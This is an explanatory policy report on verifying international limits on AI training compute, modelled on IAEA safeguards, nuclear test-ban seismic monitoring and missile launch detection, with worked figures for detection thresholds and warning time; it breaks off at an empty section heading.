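# Verifying limits on AI and cyber capabilities: what monitoring can detect and how much warning it gives

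## What has to be detected, how surely and how soon

Verification means judging whether a party is keeping to a limit it has agreed to, and monitoring means collecting the evidence for that judgment. States have done both for nuclear weapons since the Cold War, using satellites, seismometers and inspectors. Verification for artificial intelligence is newer and has mostly not been put into practice. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* dates the start of the field to the month before OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020.

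A verifier rarely sees a violation directly, so it looks for signatures, the observable traces that activities leave. Examples include seismic waves from an underground explosion, heat from a missile's exhaust, the power that a data center draws, and the purchase records for its chips. Harmless activities can leave similar traces. Earthquakes also produce seismic waves, and aluminum smelters draw as much power as a large data center. An alarm set off by a permitted or harmless activity is a false alarm.

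Most proposals for verifying limits on AI start from compute, meaning either the processing capacity or the number of calculations that developers use to train or run a model. Analysts measure a training run in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a decimal number. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. One H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at the precision usual in training. Ten thousand of them, working at 40% of that speed for 100 days, complete about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and twenty thousand would take 50 days. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, estimated that training that year's most powerful systems took around 10²⁵ FLOP.

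Compute appeals to verifiers because it depends on chips, which are physical objects kept in buildings, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. Production of the most advanced chips is also concentrated. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of them.

### The limits a verifier might have to check

The simplest limit to write down is a ceiling on training compute, which bans runs above a set number of FLOP or requires a license for them. A related rule would restrict the data centers themselves, by size, number, location or networking. If the parties must also declare their sites to each other or to an inspectorate, then an undeclared site is a violation whatever it is running. The verifier doesn't need to know what goes on inside the building, but does have to search a whole country for undeclared sites.

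A pause is a ceiling set so low that no developer may start a new frontier run. This makes one part of verification easier, because the verifier looks for any large run and doesn't have to measure whether a permitted run slightly exceeded the ceiling.

A capability ceiling would forbid models that can do certain things, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Of the possible limits, this one most directly addresses what people fear, but it is also the hardest to measure. Even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify directly, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Compute therefore serves as an imperfect proxy for capability. Mark Daley, an AI researcher at Western University in Canada, points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that better algorithms get more ability from the same compute, and that reasoning models can gain abilities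 from extra computation at the time of use, without a new training run. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a training run at a ceiling set today would, after three years, match what a run eight times that size can achieve now.

A ban on certain cyber operations, such as sabotaging power grids, limits conduct rather than equipment. The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, lists cyber hacking, bioweapons and recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) among the subjects on which the United States and China might draw red lines. Attack software can be made without a factory, and much of the evidence of an attack appears in the victim's own network, often after the intruder is already inside.

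As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement caps training compute or model capability, or obliges states to declare data centers. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a looser commitment. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, meeting in Shenzhen, had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. A week later, neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The scope is also unclear, because The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes Bessent as referring to decisions that "SI" makes, apparently meaning superintelligence. Even if these points were settled, a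 verifier could do little with the agreement, because satellites and power meters cannot detect whether an officer took part in a decision.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed the November 9 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States and China did not sign. The signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common risk limits, The Next Web reported that month in "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth".

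The nuclear arms control system, the usual model for verifying limits on AI, has weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026). Interest in AI verification has grown nonetheless. Amodo reports that on July 28, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

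### Three families of method

Wasil and colleagues describe ten ways to detect an unauthorized training run or data center, and sort them by whose cooperation each one needs. They assume that somebody is actively trying to hide the run or data center.

Arms controllers use the term "national technical means" for methods that need no cooperation from the suspect, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence. Wasil and colleagues extend the term to five methods. Satellites can look for cooling equipment and waste heat. Grid data, which a rival might have to obtain by espionage, can show a large unexplained load. An analyst can also use the energy reaching a site to estimate roughly how many FLOP it performs, though perhaps only well enough to detect large violations. Customs records can show more chips entering a region than its declared sites would need. Banks can flag unusual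 purchases of hardware, and insiders can report violations. The paper also describes a way to evade each method. A state can put the data center underground and pump its heat into a large body of water, or build it inside a power plant. It can also buy through shell companies, make chips domestically or use older ones, and keep the staff small.

Other methods work only if the suspect lets inspectors in. Inspectors could count chips at a data center, check output at a semiconductor plant, or interview staff and review training records at an AI developer. But an inspector in a data center sees racks of identical machines, and Wasil and colleagues think that catching a forbidden run through such inspections would probably require chips that log their own activity.

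Monitoring methods built into the hardware need the agreement of chip manufacturers. A chip could transmit its location, or send a notice when somebody uses it for a forbidden purpose. Experts disagree about how soon such chips could exist. Estimates gathered by the UN Scientific Advisory Board range from production at scale in two years, for tens of millions of dollars, to total impossibility.

No single method suffices, so Wasil and colleagues suggest layering several, like slices of Swiss cheese, so that each covers gaps in the others. Three methods that each catch half of all violations would together miss only one in eight if they failed independently, but methods can share weaknesses. Energy monitoring misses a data center inside a power plant, and a heat sensor may well miss it too, because the plant gives off heat of its own. A cheat careful enough to use shell companies is probably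 careful about staff as well. Against a competent adversary, real methods will therefore catch fewer violations than the calculation suggests, and nobody can say how many fewer without testing the methods together.

Verification tools differ in availability as much as in reliability. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Krawec rated a shared database of public information on models and hardware high for feasibility, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. A compute limit would depend heavily on an itemized hardware inventory for each data center, which Krawec rated low because it requires an international body with the power to demand one.

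### Size, probability and time

A verifier needs a goal to judge whether its methods are good enough, and the IAEA has the best-documented example. Its safeguards exist to detect whether a state has diverted nuclear material from civilian use. Their founding document refers to "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" but doesn't put a number on either. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, describes how an advisory group of technical experts worked on the problem for several years and in 1977 proposed figures for the size of diversion that matters, the probability of detecting it, the time allowed and the tolerable rate of false alarms. The group offered these figures as provisional guidelines, and they are still the basis of the system.

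In the current edition of its safeguards glossary the IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20% of the uranium is the fissile isotope uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kg of that isotope. The time allowed depends on how much work still separates the material from a bomb. The IAEA set out its timeliness goals in the glossary's 2001 edition, for states in which it has not yet ruled out undeclared nuclear activity:

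| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make it into metal bomb components | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from oxides and other compounds | One month |
| The same materials inside irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20% uranium-235) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

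A bomb can be made with less material than the IAEA's "significant quantity", though people often take that quantity for the minimum. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg of plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8 kg. Cochran, using estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, says a 20-kiloton weapon needs between 3 and 6 kg, depending on the builder's skill. Moore explains that halving the IAEA's figure would mean inspecting about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money. The figure therefore reflects both the physics and what member states will fund.

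Measurement error also limits how small a diversion inspectors can detect. Cochran reports that at a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, the accounts are off by 0.5 to 1% of throughput even when everyone is honest. At a pilot plant handling 80 tonnes of fuel a year, that error amounts to between half and one significant quantity. Some commercial plants are ten times as large, and a state could remove 8 kg from one in about a month without inspectors being able to tell the loss from ordinary error. Inspectors of AI chips would face the same problem. In a country with a million declared chips, an inventory accurate to 1% could miss 10,000 of them. If those were H100s, they would be enough for the 100-day run calculated above.

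The 2001 glossary gives two working values for the detection probability of checks based on accounting: 90% where the IAEA wants a high chance of detection and 20% where it will accept a low one. How useful a 20% chance is depends on how often the check is repeated. If an inspector repeats it every month, the checks are independent and the shortfall remains, the chance of detecting it within a year is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. The chance within the first month is still only 20%. A detection probability therefore means little without a stated period, and the IAEA's current planning targets specify the required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given time.

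An inspectorate can catch more cheats by lowering its threshold for suspicion, but it will also raise more false alarms. The agency usually accepts a chance of 5% or less per test that its statistics will show material missing when none is. At 5%, a hundred tests a year in honest facilities would still produce about five false alarms. Each one means investigating an innocent operator, which uses staff and goodwill the inspectorate will need for a real case.

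An agreement on AI would have to answer the same questions. Daley asks how large an undeclared run the regime must detect, with what probability, and how quickly. He adds a complication that plutonium does not present, which is that developers might split one run across several firms or countries, keeping each share below the threshold. The parties would have to agree on how to add the shares up. They would also need to revise the significant quantity of compute regularly, because the compute needed for a given capability falls as methods improve, whereas physics sets a fixed minimum for the plutonium in a bomb.

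### Lead time and usable margin

Two simple subtractions connect a detection goal to what a government can do with it. Breakout time, B, runs from the start of a violation to a usable forbidden capability. Detection delay, D, runs from the same start to the first alarm. The difference is the lead time:

L = B − D

Lead time is not yet time in which anyone can act. The verifier must confirm that the alarm is real, which takes C, and governments must decide on a response and carry it out, which takes R. What remains is the usable margin:

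M = L − C − R

In a hypothetical example, a forbidden training run needs 120 days to produce a usable model. Monitors notice unexplained power use after 45 days, so the lead time L is 75 days. Confirmation takes 30 days and the response another 30, which leaves a margin M of 15 days. If the monitors notice on day 70 instead, the lead time is 50 days but the margin is minus 10. The response then comes ten days after the model is usable, even though the violation was detected well before the run finished.

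For an attack, lead time is the time between the alarm and the harm. As with a build-up, confirming the alarm and responding to it use up some of that time.

Under the IAEA's own goals, the formula can give a negative L. A state with plutonium metal and everything else prepared needs 7 to 10 days to finish the components, but the detection goal is one month. If the state removes the metal just after an inspection and inspectors return 30 days later, L is 10 − 30, or minus 20 days. Cochran called the mismatch puzzling. The agency's conversion times leave out transport and final assembly, so breakout takes somewhat longer. They also assume that the state has already built and tested all the other parts of the weapon. Unannounced inspections help because a state that cannot predict the next visit cannot time the removal to follow the last one.

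More frequent visits would not solve this problem. Cochran argued that even a period equal to the conversion time is far too short for diplomacy, because the IAEA's staff must write a report to the agency's Board of Governors, and the Board must then report to the UN Security Council. Suppose those steps took 30 days. With B at 10 days, even an alarm in the first minute would leave a margin of minus 20 days. Faster detection cannot close that gap, so B has to be longer, which in the nuclear case means keeping separated plutonium out of a state's hands.

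Limits that keep hidden stocks of chips small also lengthen breakout time for AI, because a training run takes longer on fewer chips. A run that takes 100 days on 10,000 H100s takes 400 days on 2,500, if the cheat uses them equally well. Each day added to breakout time is worth as much as a day saved by faster detection.

### Information and warning

A regime that detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides, in Daley's words, "information, not a warning". Copying rules out most of the remedies. Inspectors can in principle find and remove a stock of plutonium, which cannot be copied. A trained model is a file, and once copies sit on machines that the verifier does not know about, switching off the data center that made it accomplishes little. Developers also save intermediate versions during a run, so a usable model may exist before the planned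 end date, and a careful verifier would count B to that earlier point.

Detecting a violation late can still justify penalties and correct a government's picture of what its rival can do. The prospect of exposure may also deter a state that is still deciding whether to cheat. IAEA safeguards rely heavily on deterrence. Their stated purpose includes deterrence "by the risk of early detection", although the agency concedes that deterrence is essentially impossible to quantify. A short or negative margin is therefore a less serious flaw in a system meant to make cheating unattractive than in one meant to stop cheating already under way. But deterrence works only if the penalty after the fact outweighs the gain, and a government that expects a decisive and lasting advantage from one AI model may accept being caught.

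Daley's design would shorten each term in the subtraction. Records that the hardware issues during training would cut detection delay, and a rapid procedure for challenging a suspicious site would cut confirmation. Consequences that the parties settle in advance, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access, would save the weeks that governments otherwise spend deciding how to respond. But the parties must be willing to impose those consequences, or R never ends and no lead time is long enough. New Paradigms Forum's *Some Thoughts on Modern Arms Control Challenges* argues that a party unwilling to act on a violation has little reason to want good verification, or even a treaty.

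### Inside a state and between states

Panda and McKeon (2026), who have both worked on nuclear weapons policy, complain in *Trust, but P(verify)* that writers on AI tend to mix up two nuclear traditions, IAEA safeguards and arms control verification. Under safeguards, an outside agency checks inside a state that its civilian nuclear program is civilian, and a state that refuses or fails the checks is in noncompliance. In arms control verification, states agree on a limit and a protocol, and each then judges whether the other's observed behavior fits. This can be extremely intrusive, as under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, or entirely remote, like the worldwide sensor network for the treaty banning nuclear tests. *If you can't trust then verify* describes an intrusive case in which American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile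 factory, x-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the equivalent in Utah.

The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, describes the tone of American–Russian arms control as "trust but verify" and that of the safeguards inspectors as "never trust, just verify."

This distinction affects the three numbers. Eight kilograms of plutonium is a sensible threshold for a country with no nuclear weapons, because it could be enough for the first one. The same threshold would make little sense between two powers that own thousands of warheads. Between rivals, a violation is significant if it would shift the balance before the other side could catch up, which depends on what both already have. A secret training run in a country with no frontier developer is therefore a different violation from one of the same size in the United States or China.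 Rivals must also be willing to undergo whatever inspection they demand of each other, a constraint that doesn't apply to safeguards in non-weapon states.

Proposals for AI often combine the arms control and safeguards traditions. In Daley's reference case, the United States and China make an arms control agreement to declare every training run above a set size and to prohibit undeclared ones. But each government would also bind its laboratories and cloud providers by national law to keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories, which looks much more like safeguards. The combination makes sense because private companies own most of the machines. It involves two thresholds, one for what a company must report and another for what would justify a crisis between governments, and drafters would do well to keep them separate.

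Panda and McKeon's first piece of advice to the AI field is to avoid worst-case thinking. The more a technology could do, they observe, the harder governments find it to drop the most frightening scenario from their plans, and uncertainty about an adversary's capabilities then does harm in itself. Imperfect verification should therefore be compared with having none. *Inspections Without Inspectors*, published by the Federation of American Scientists before New START expired, predicted that losing verifiable limits and shared data would push the US and Russian militaries into planning for worst-case scenarios. A regime that catches seven violations in ten falls well short of a perfect one, but it looks better than leaving two governments to guess at each other's capabilities.

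This is in tension with the premise of Wasil and colleagues that the other side is trying to hide. A verifier has to take evasion seriously, but Panda and McKeon caution against going further and requiring proof that no conceivable evasion could succeed. No regime can meet that standard, and opponents of an agreement know it. Daley expects some of them to present each hypothetical loophole as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable, much as the number of inspections helped to divide Moscow and Washington in 1963, when Moscow offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. He also thinks the demand for certainty could escalate. More certainty requires more access, and access exposes secrets, so the inspected state restricts what it shows. The remaining doubt then becomes an argument for a still higher standard.

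The IAEA has partly moved away from worst-case assumptions. In the criteria it developed between 1988 and 1995, it assumed that any state might already have everything needed to turn diverted material into a weapon, regardless of what was known about that state. The agency now uses plans for individual states, which take account of factors such as technical capability and record of cooperation, and it may accept longer detection times where it has found no sign of undeclared material. It relies on years of inspection data to do this. The parties to a first AI agreement would have no such data, so they would probably begin with strict goals, and they would need to agree at the outset what evidence would allow them to loosen those goals later.

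## How nuclear tests and missile launches are detected

States have monitored nuclear tests and missile launches since the early Cold War, and there is a long public record of successes, doubtful cases and false alarms for both. The two differ mainly in timing, since test-ban monitors look for explosions that have already happened, while missile warning crews look for launches whose warheads may land half an hour later.

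### Four kinds of sensor

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small. It is not in force, because 44 listed states must all ratify it first. Nine have yet to do so, including the United States and China, as well as Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The monitoring network operates anyway. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), in Vienna, has 307 of a planned 337 facilities running. CTBTO's *International Monitoring System* describes four kinds of station:

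| Sensor | Planned stations | What it records | Time for a signal to travel 3,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Waves in rock from an underground explosion | About 6 minutes |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the ocean from an underwater explosion | About 35 minutes |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air, too low for people to hear | About 3 hours |
| Radionuclide | 80, plus 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and gases in the air | Days, depending on the wind |

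Eleven hydroacoustic stations can cover the oceans because sound travels thousands of kilometers in deep water with little loss. Air is noisier, and CTBTO's *Monitoring Technologies* lists volcanoes, meteors, storms, auroras, aircraft and rocket launches among the sources of infrasound besides nuclear explosions.

Nuclear tests are now detected mainly by seismic stations, since no state has tested above ground since China did in 1980. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes how the data center in Vienna turns the stations' recordings into a list of events. Software compares the average strength of the last few moments of a recording with the average over a longer period, and logs a signal when the ratio passes a set level. Many stations are arrays of instruments spread over several kilometers. Adding their recordings together strengthens a real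 signal relative to the noise by up to the square root of the number of instruments, or up to fourfold for sixteen instruments. A second program then searches for a single place and time that would account for signals at several stations, and analysts review the result. About 60% of the events in the final bulletin start from the software's proposals, and the rest come from other procedures, including searches that analysts begin from scratch.

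This process is quick for a large test. Signals from North Korea's sixth and most recent test, on September 3, 2017, reached more than 100 of the network's facilities within hours, according to CTBTO's *The longest nuclear test-free period since 1945* (2026). The network also detected the previous five tests.

### Explosion, earthquake or quarry blast

An underground explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, which mostly produces compressional waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger shear waves. Seismologists compare the strength of these two wave types at each station. They also estimate depth, because an event 20 km down is too deep to be a bomb. A third method compares the waves that pass through the Earth with those that travel along its surface, which are usually weaker for an explosion. These methods work best with many stations,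 because an earthquake radiates unevenly and can look like an explosion from one direction.

Older recordings from the same area also help distinguish earthquakes from nuclear tests. In February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 event occurred near Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the event's waveforms resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of past nuclear tests.

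The way miners set off explosives spares test-ban monitors most of the false alarms that mining could otherwise cause. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) reported that industry used about 5 million tonnes of explosive a year, with a few hundred blasts above 1,000 tonnes. If those blasts shook the ground as efficiently as a well-buried bomb, seismologists would detect hundreds of events a year above magnitude 4.5, and several an hour between 3 and 3.5. The real numbers are about a hundred times smaller. Miners usually fire many charges in sequence, to break rock rather than shake the ground. This typically lowers the magnitude by 1.5 to 2 units, which makes the signal about 30 to 100 times weaker because magnitude scales are logarithmic.

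Radioactive gas can show that an explosion was nuclear, whereas seismic waves cannot, because a large enough chemical charge produces the same waves. Fission produces several radioactive forms of xenon, a noble gas that hardly reacts with anything. Other fission products stick to rock or stay in the melted cavity, but xenon can seep up through cracks for days or weeks and then drift with the wind. Half of the form most often used for detection, xenon-133, decays in a little over five days, so a detection points to a recent release. Nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so analysts have to compare the proportions of the different forms and trace the winds backward to rule out those sources.

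This confirmation is slower than the seismic alarm and does not always come. After North Korea's first test, in October 2006, a station in northern Canada detected xenon about two weeks later. The network found none after the second test, in 2009. After the third, in February 2013, a station in Japan detected xenon 55 days later, when less than a thousandth of the original xenon-133 remained. North Korea had announced all three tests, so the delay mattered little. If it had denied them, the network's confirmation time C would have been weeks, even though the detection delay D was minutes.

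### From magnitude to yield

Yield is the energy of an explosion, which physicists express as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. For the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, Khalturin and colleagues cite this relation between yield Y, in kilotons, and body-wave magnitude m_b, which seismologists measure from waves that pass through the Earth's interior:

m_b = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

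A 1-kiloton test has a seismic magnitude of 4.45, and a 10-kiloton test has a magnitude of 5.2. North Korea's 2017 test had a magnitude of about 6.1, which implies a yield of roughly 160 kilotons. Because magnitude rises with the logarithm of yield, an error of only 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by more than a third.

The constants also depend on the rock. At the Nevada Test Site, magnitude is 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y, so the same bomb produces a magnitude about half a unit lower there than in Kazakhstan. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. A Soviet test at that limit would have a magnitude of about 6.1, which an analyst using the Nevada constants would convert to about 470 kilotons. Disagreement over how large a correction to apply contributed to American accusations of Soviet cheating, and the treaty did not enter into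 force until 1990.

A similar misunderstanding arose in 1960, when the Soviet delegation to test-ban talks reported that a 660-ton chemical explosion had produced as strong a seismic signal as a 5-kiloton explosion would in Nevada. The American physicist Albert Latter wrote that he did "not accept the Russian statement" because it came without confirming details. Khalturin and colleagues consider the Soviet report understandable, given what seismologists now know about the two sites.

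### The threshold and how to get under it

The treaty sets no minimum yield, so it has no counterpart to the IAEA's significant quantity, but the sensors have a practical limit. The network's designers aimed to detect explosions of 1 kiloton, and the CTBTO now puts its capability at about 500 tonnes, or magnitude 4.2 by the Semipalatinsk relation. CTBTO head Robert Floyd said in April 2026 that the organization is "way less confident" below that level, as Rudaw reported. Kitov's similar figures for western China suggest that the official bulletin is complete only above about magnitude 4 in the region around Lop Nur.

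The detection threshold is lower at places where seismologists have recorded tests before. They can use an old recording as a template and search new data for signals of the same shape, even ones too weak to stand out from the noise. Kitov says this method can lower the threshold tenfold. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a 2020 report in which two Livermore researchers put the threshold at known test sites as low as a few tons.

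A state could also weaken the seismic signal at its source by hanging the bomb in a large underground cavity, instead of placing it in close contact with rock as in an ordinary underground test. The pressure then falls before it reaches the cavity walls. This is called decoupling, and it is complete when the rock flexes without crushing or cracking. Beyond that point a bigger cavity brings no further benefit, and some seismic waves always escape (National Research Council, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 2012).

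The strongest decoupling on record, in a salt dome, had a factor of 70. Liang describes this as a cut in the measured yield, which would make a 1-kiloton test look like one of about 14 tonnes, with a magnitude of 3.1. If the factor instead applies to the strength of the waves, the test's magnitude would be log₁₀ 70, or 1.85 units, lower than without decoupling, which gives 2.6. Khalturin and colleagues put a fully decoupled 5-kiloton test between 3 and 3.5, which fits the second interpretation better. Under both interpretations, the signal from a 1-kiloton test is far below the network's threshold. In hard rock, like that at China's Lop Nur site, the factor is lower, about 20 to 40.

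The cavity must be large. The National Research Council gives a radius of about 25 m for a 1-kiloton explosion in salt at a depth of 1 km, which means excavating and hiding about 65,000 cubic meters of salt. The volume grows in proportion to the yield. Long tunnels are easier to dig than spheres, but Kitov reports that they weaken the signal by a factor of only 5 to 10.

Kitov thinks vapor leaking through cracks in hard rock would make such a test easy to detect even without a seismic signal, though thick salt could seal the vapor in. This seems optimistic about detection, because the network found no xenon after North Korea's second test, even though that test was larger than a kiloton and publicly known.

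Government scientists are still studying how decoupling works. On September 30, 2026, the NNSA, the American nuclear weapons agency, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve detection of decoupled nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). It released tracer chemicals at the same time and recorded the results with seismic, infrasound, electromagnetic and gas sensors.

### An ambiguous case at Lop Nur

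The announcement of that experiment referred to a test that the United States says China carried out at Lop Nur on June 22, 2020. Thomas DiNanno, an undersecretary of state, made the accusation in Geneva on February 6, 2026. He said that China had tried to hide the test by decoupling and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. Eleven days later his colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. "There is very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion," he said, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

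On February 6, the test-ban organization (CTBTO, 2026) replied that its network had not detected any event with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) then published an interview in which a Chinese ambassador cited this statement to refute the accusation. The statement could not refute it, because a network with a threshold of 500 tonnes would be expected to miss a smaller test. On February 17, CTBTO (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small events, far below 500 tonnes, 12 seconds apart at 9:18 UTC. It could not assess their cause with confidence from this data alone. The second statement is compatible with the first but makes it less reassuring. In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, Osugi (2026) notes that nobody has explained why the organization waited until the day of Yeaw's speech to mention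 the two events.

Magnitude 2.75 corresponds to a yield of about 5 tonnes under the Semipalatinsk relation and about 36 tonnes under the Nevada one. Published estimates are similar. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, calculated 3 to 15 tonnes. Ben Dando, who heads its seismology and verification work, told NPR that the yield might be tens of tons, or, if a cavity had muffled the event, hundreds of tons or even a kiloton.

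NORSAR found that the compressional waves were strong relative to the shear waves, as they would be in an explosion. But the signal was weak and only one station recorded it well, so an earthquake remains possible, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute a test. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the Berlin research institute SWP, leans further toward the American view. It places the source beneath the test site and treats the second signal as the collapse of the cavity after the blast. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two signals do not fit this well. Osugi puts them more than a hundred kilometers from the test site, and they are nearly 60 km apart, whereas a bomb and its collapsing cavity would share one location. With so few stations, the coordinates could easily be wrong by that much, so they neither support the theory nor rule it out.

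Other evidence has not settled the matter. No one has announced a detection of radioactive gas. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in images of the site. Kitov searched three days of data with the template method and found 30 small events in a wide area around the site, 12 of them on June 22. Their timing suggested that most came from mining and other industry. When a region can have a dozen such events in a day, a small tremor is weak evidence of a test unless seismologists can locate it precisely.

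Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the US government has evidence beyond the seismic data. If it doesn't, he is far more confident than one station's data can justify. On-site inspectors might have found gas or a cavity, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. The public accusation came more than five and a half years after the event.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the network's record. However, a violation that the network missed would be known only if it came to light in some other way, and tests below the detection threshold may never do so.

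### How much certainty is enough

Governments were already arguing over how much doubt to accept in verifying a test ban before the monitoring network existed. In 1963, Moscow and Washington disagreed over whether to allow three or seven on-site inspections a year. The dispute arose because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some suspicious sites, and Moscow saw every visit as an opportunity for spying.

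Daley points out that neither number of inspections, seven or three, came from a technical expert. Seismology could not supply a number because governments had to decide how large a chance of being caught would deter a cheat and how much spying to accept. Suppose that each year left 70 unexplained events, one of them a secret test. Seven inspections chosen at random would have a 10% chance of finding it, and three would have about a 4% chance. Inspecting the most suspicious sites first would improve the odds, but neither number would make detection nearly certain. The talks on a full ban failed, though the two sides had other disagreements as well. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal.

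According to Daley's summary, Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist who wrote a history of nuclear verification, concludes from such episodes that instruments' detection limits and false alarm rates narrow the range of reasonable positions. In her view, politicians decide how much risk to accept within that range, and some use real uncertainty to get the result they already want. Decoupling was one such uncertainty. Opponents of a test ban assumed that an evader would have ideal geology and no leaks, and they treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying. Supporters stressed how hard the evasion would be and what a state would risk if caught. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard followed from the science. The US Senate rejected the comprehensive test ban treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and the stated reasons included the difficulty of verifying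 it in Russia and China.

The detection threshold still matters despite Gallagher's argument, because what a cheat can learn depends on the yield. Liang reports the National Academies' assessment that undetected tests below 100 tons could help with weapon safety and simple low-yield designs, while tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help to improve implosion weapons. A government worried about improved implosion weapons has more reason to pay for better sensors than one worried only about new hydrogen bombs.

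Technical work can at least narrow the dispute. From 1976 the Group of Scientific Experts, which brought together seismologists from both Cold War blocs and from neutral states, met in Geneva to design a worldwide monitoring network. Its members exchanged data in large trials in 1984 and 1991, and a third trial was running when diplomats completed the treaty in 1996. Daley takes this as evidence that rivals can test verification methods together before they agree on a limit. But he calls the group an imperfect model for AI, because its work took two decades and relied on existing arms control institutions. He proposes that laboratories, chip makers and agencies run short cycles of tests on what each monitoring method can detect, what secrets it exposes and how quickly it gives warning. Such trials could prevent a repeat of Latter's exchange with the Soviet delegation, in which neither side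 could check the other's figures.

### Detecting a missile launch

A ballistic missile is easiest to detect in its first few minutes, while its engines are burning. Hot water vapor and carbon dioxide in the exhaust radiate strongly in certain infrared bands. The lower atmosphere absorbs those bands, so the Earth looks fairly dark in them from a satellite, and the plume looks bright once the missile has climbed above the thickest air and cloud. Since 1970, the United States has kept satellites in orbit to detect these plumes. Most stay above fixed points on the equator at an altitude of about 36,000 km, where each can observe nearly a third of the planet.

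Infrared satellites raise the first alarm roughly a minute after ignition. Computers follow the plume to estimate where the missile started, what type it is and roughly where it is heading. A long-range missile's engines stop after three to five minutes. The warheads then coast through space, too cool for these satellites to track, and large ground radars have to find them as they rise over the horizon. For a missile flying from Russia or China to the United States, that happens perhaps ten to fifteen minutes after launch. The United States looks for confirmation from both systems because a fault or unusual light that causes a false alarm in an infrared sensor is unlikely to cause one in a radar at the same moment.

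A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between continents. If the satellite alarm comes 1 minute after launch, the lead time is 29 minutes. If radar confirmation arrives at minute 12, officers have 18 minutes left to assess the attack, reach the head of government, explain the options and send out orders. A missile from a submarine close to the coast may arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, or sooner on a flattened path. If it takes 12 minutes, an alarm at minute 1 leaves 11 minutes for radar confirmation and all of these steps. Better sensors could add at most one minute to the 29-minute or 11-minute lead time, because the alarm already comes one minute after launch.

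At first, a peaceful launch looks much like an attack. Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching long-range ballistic missiles, which prevents many false alarms.

### Four false alarms

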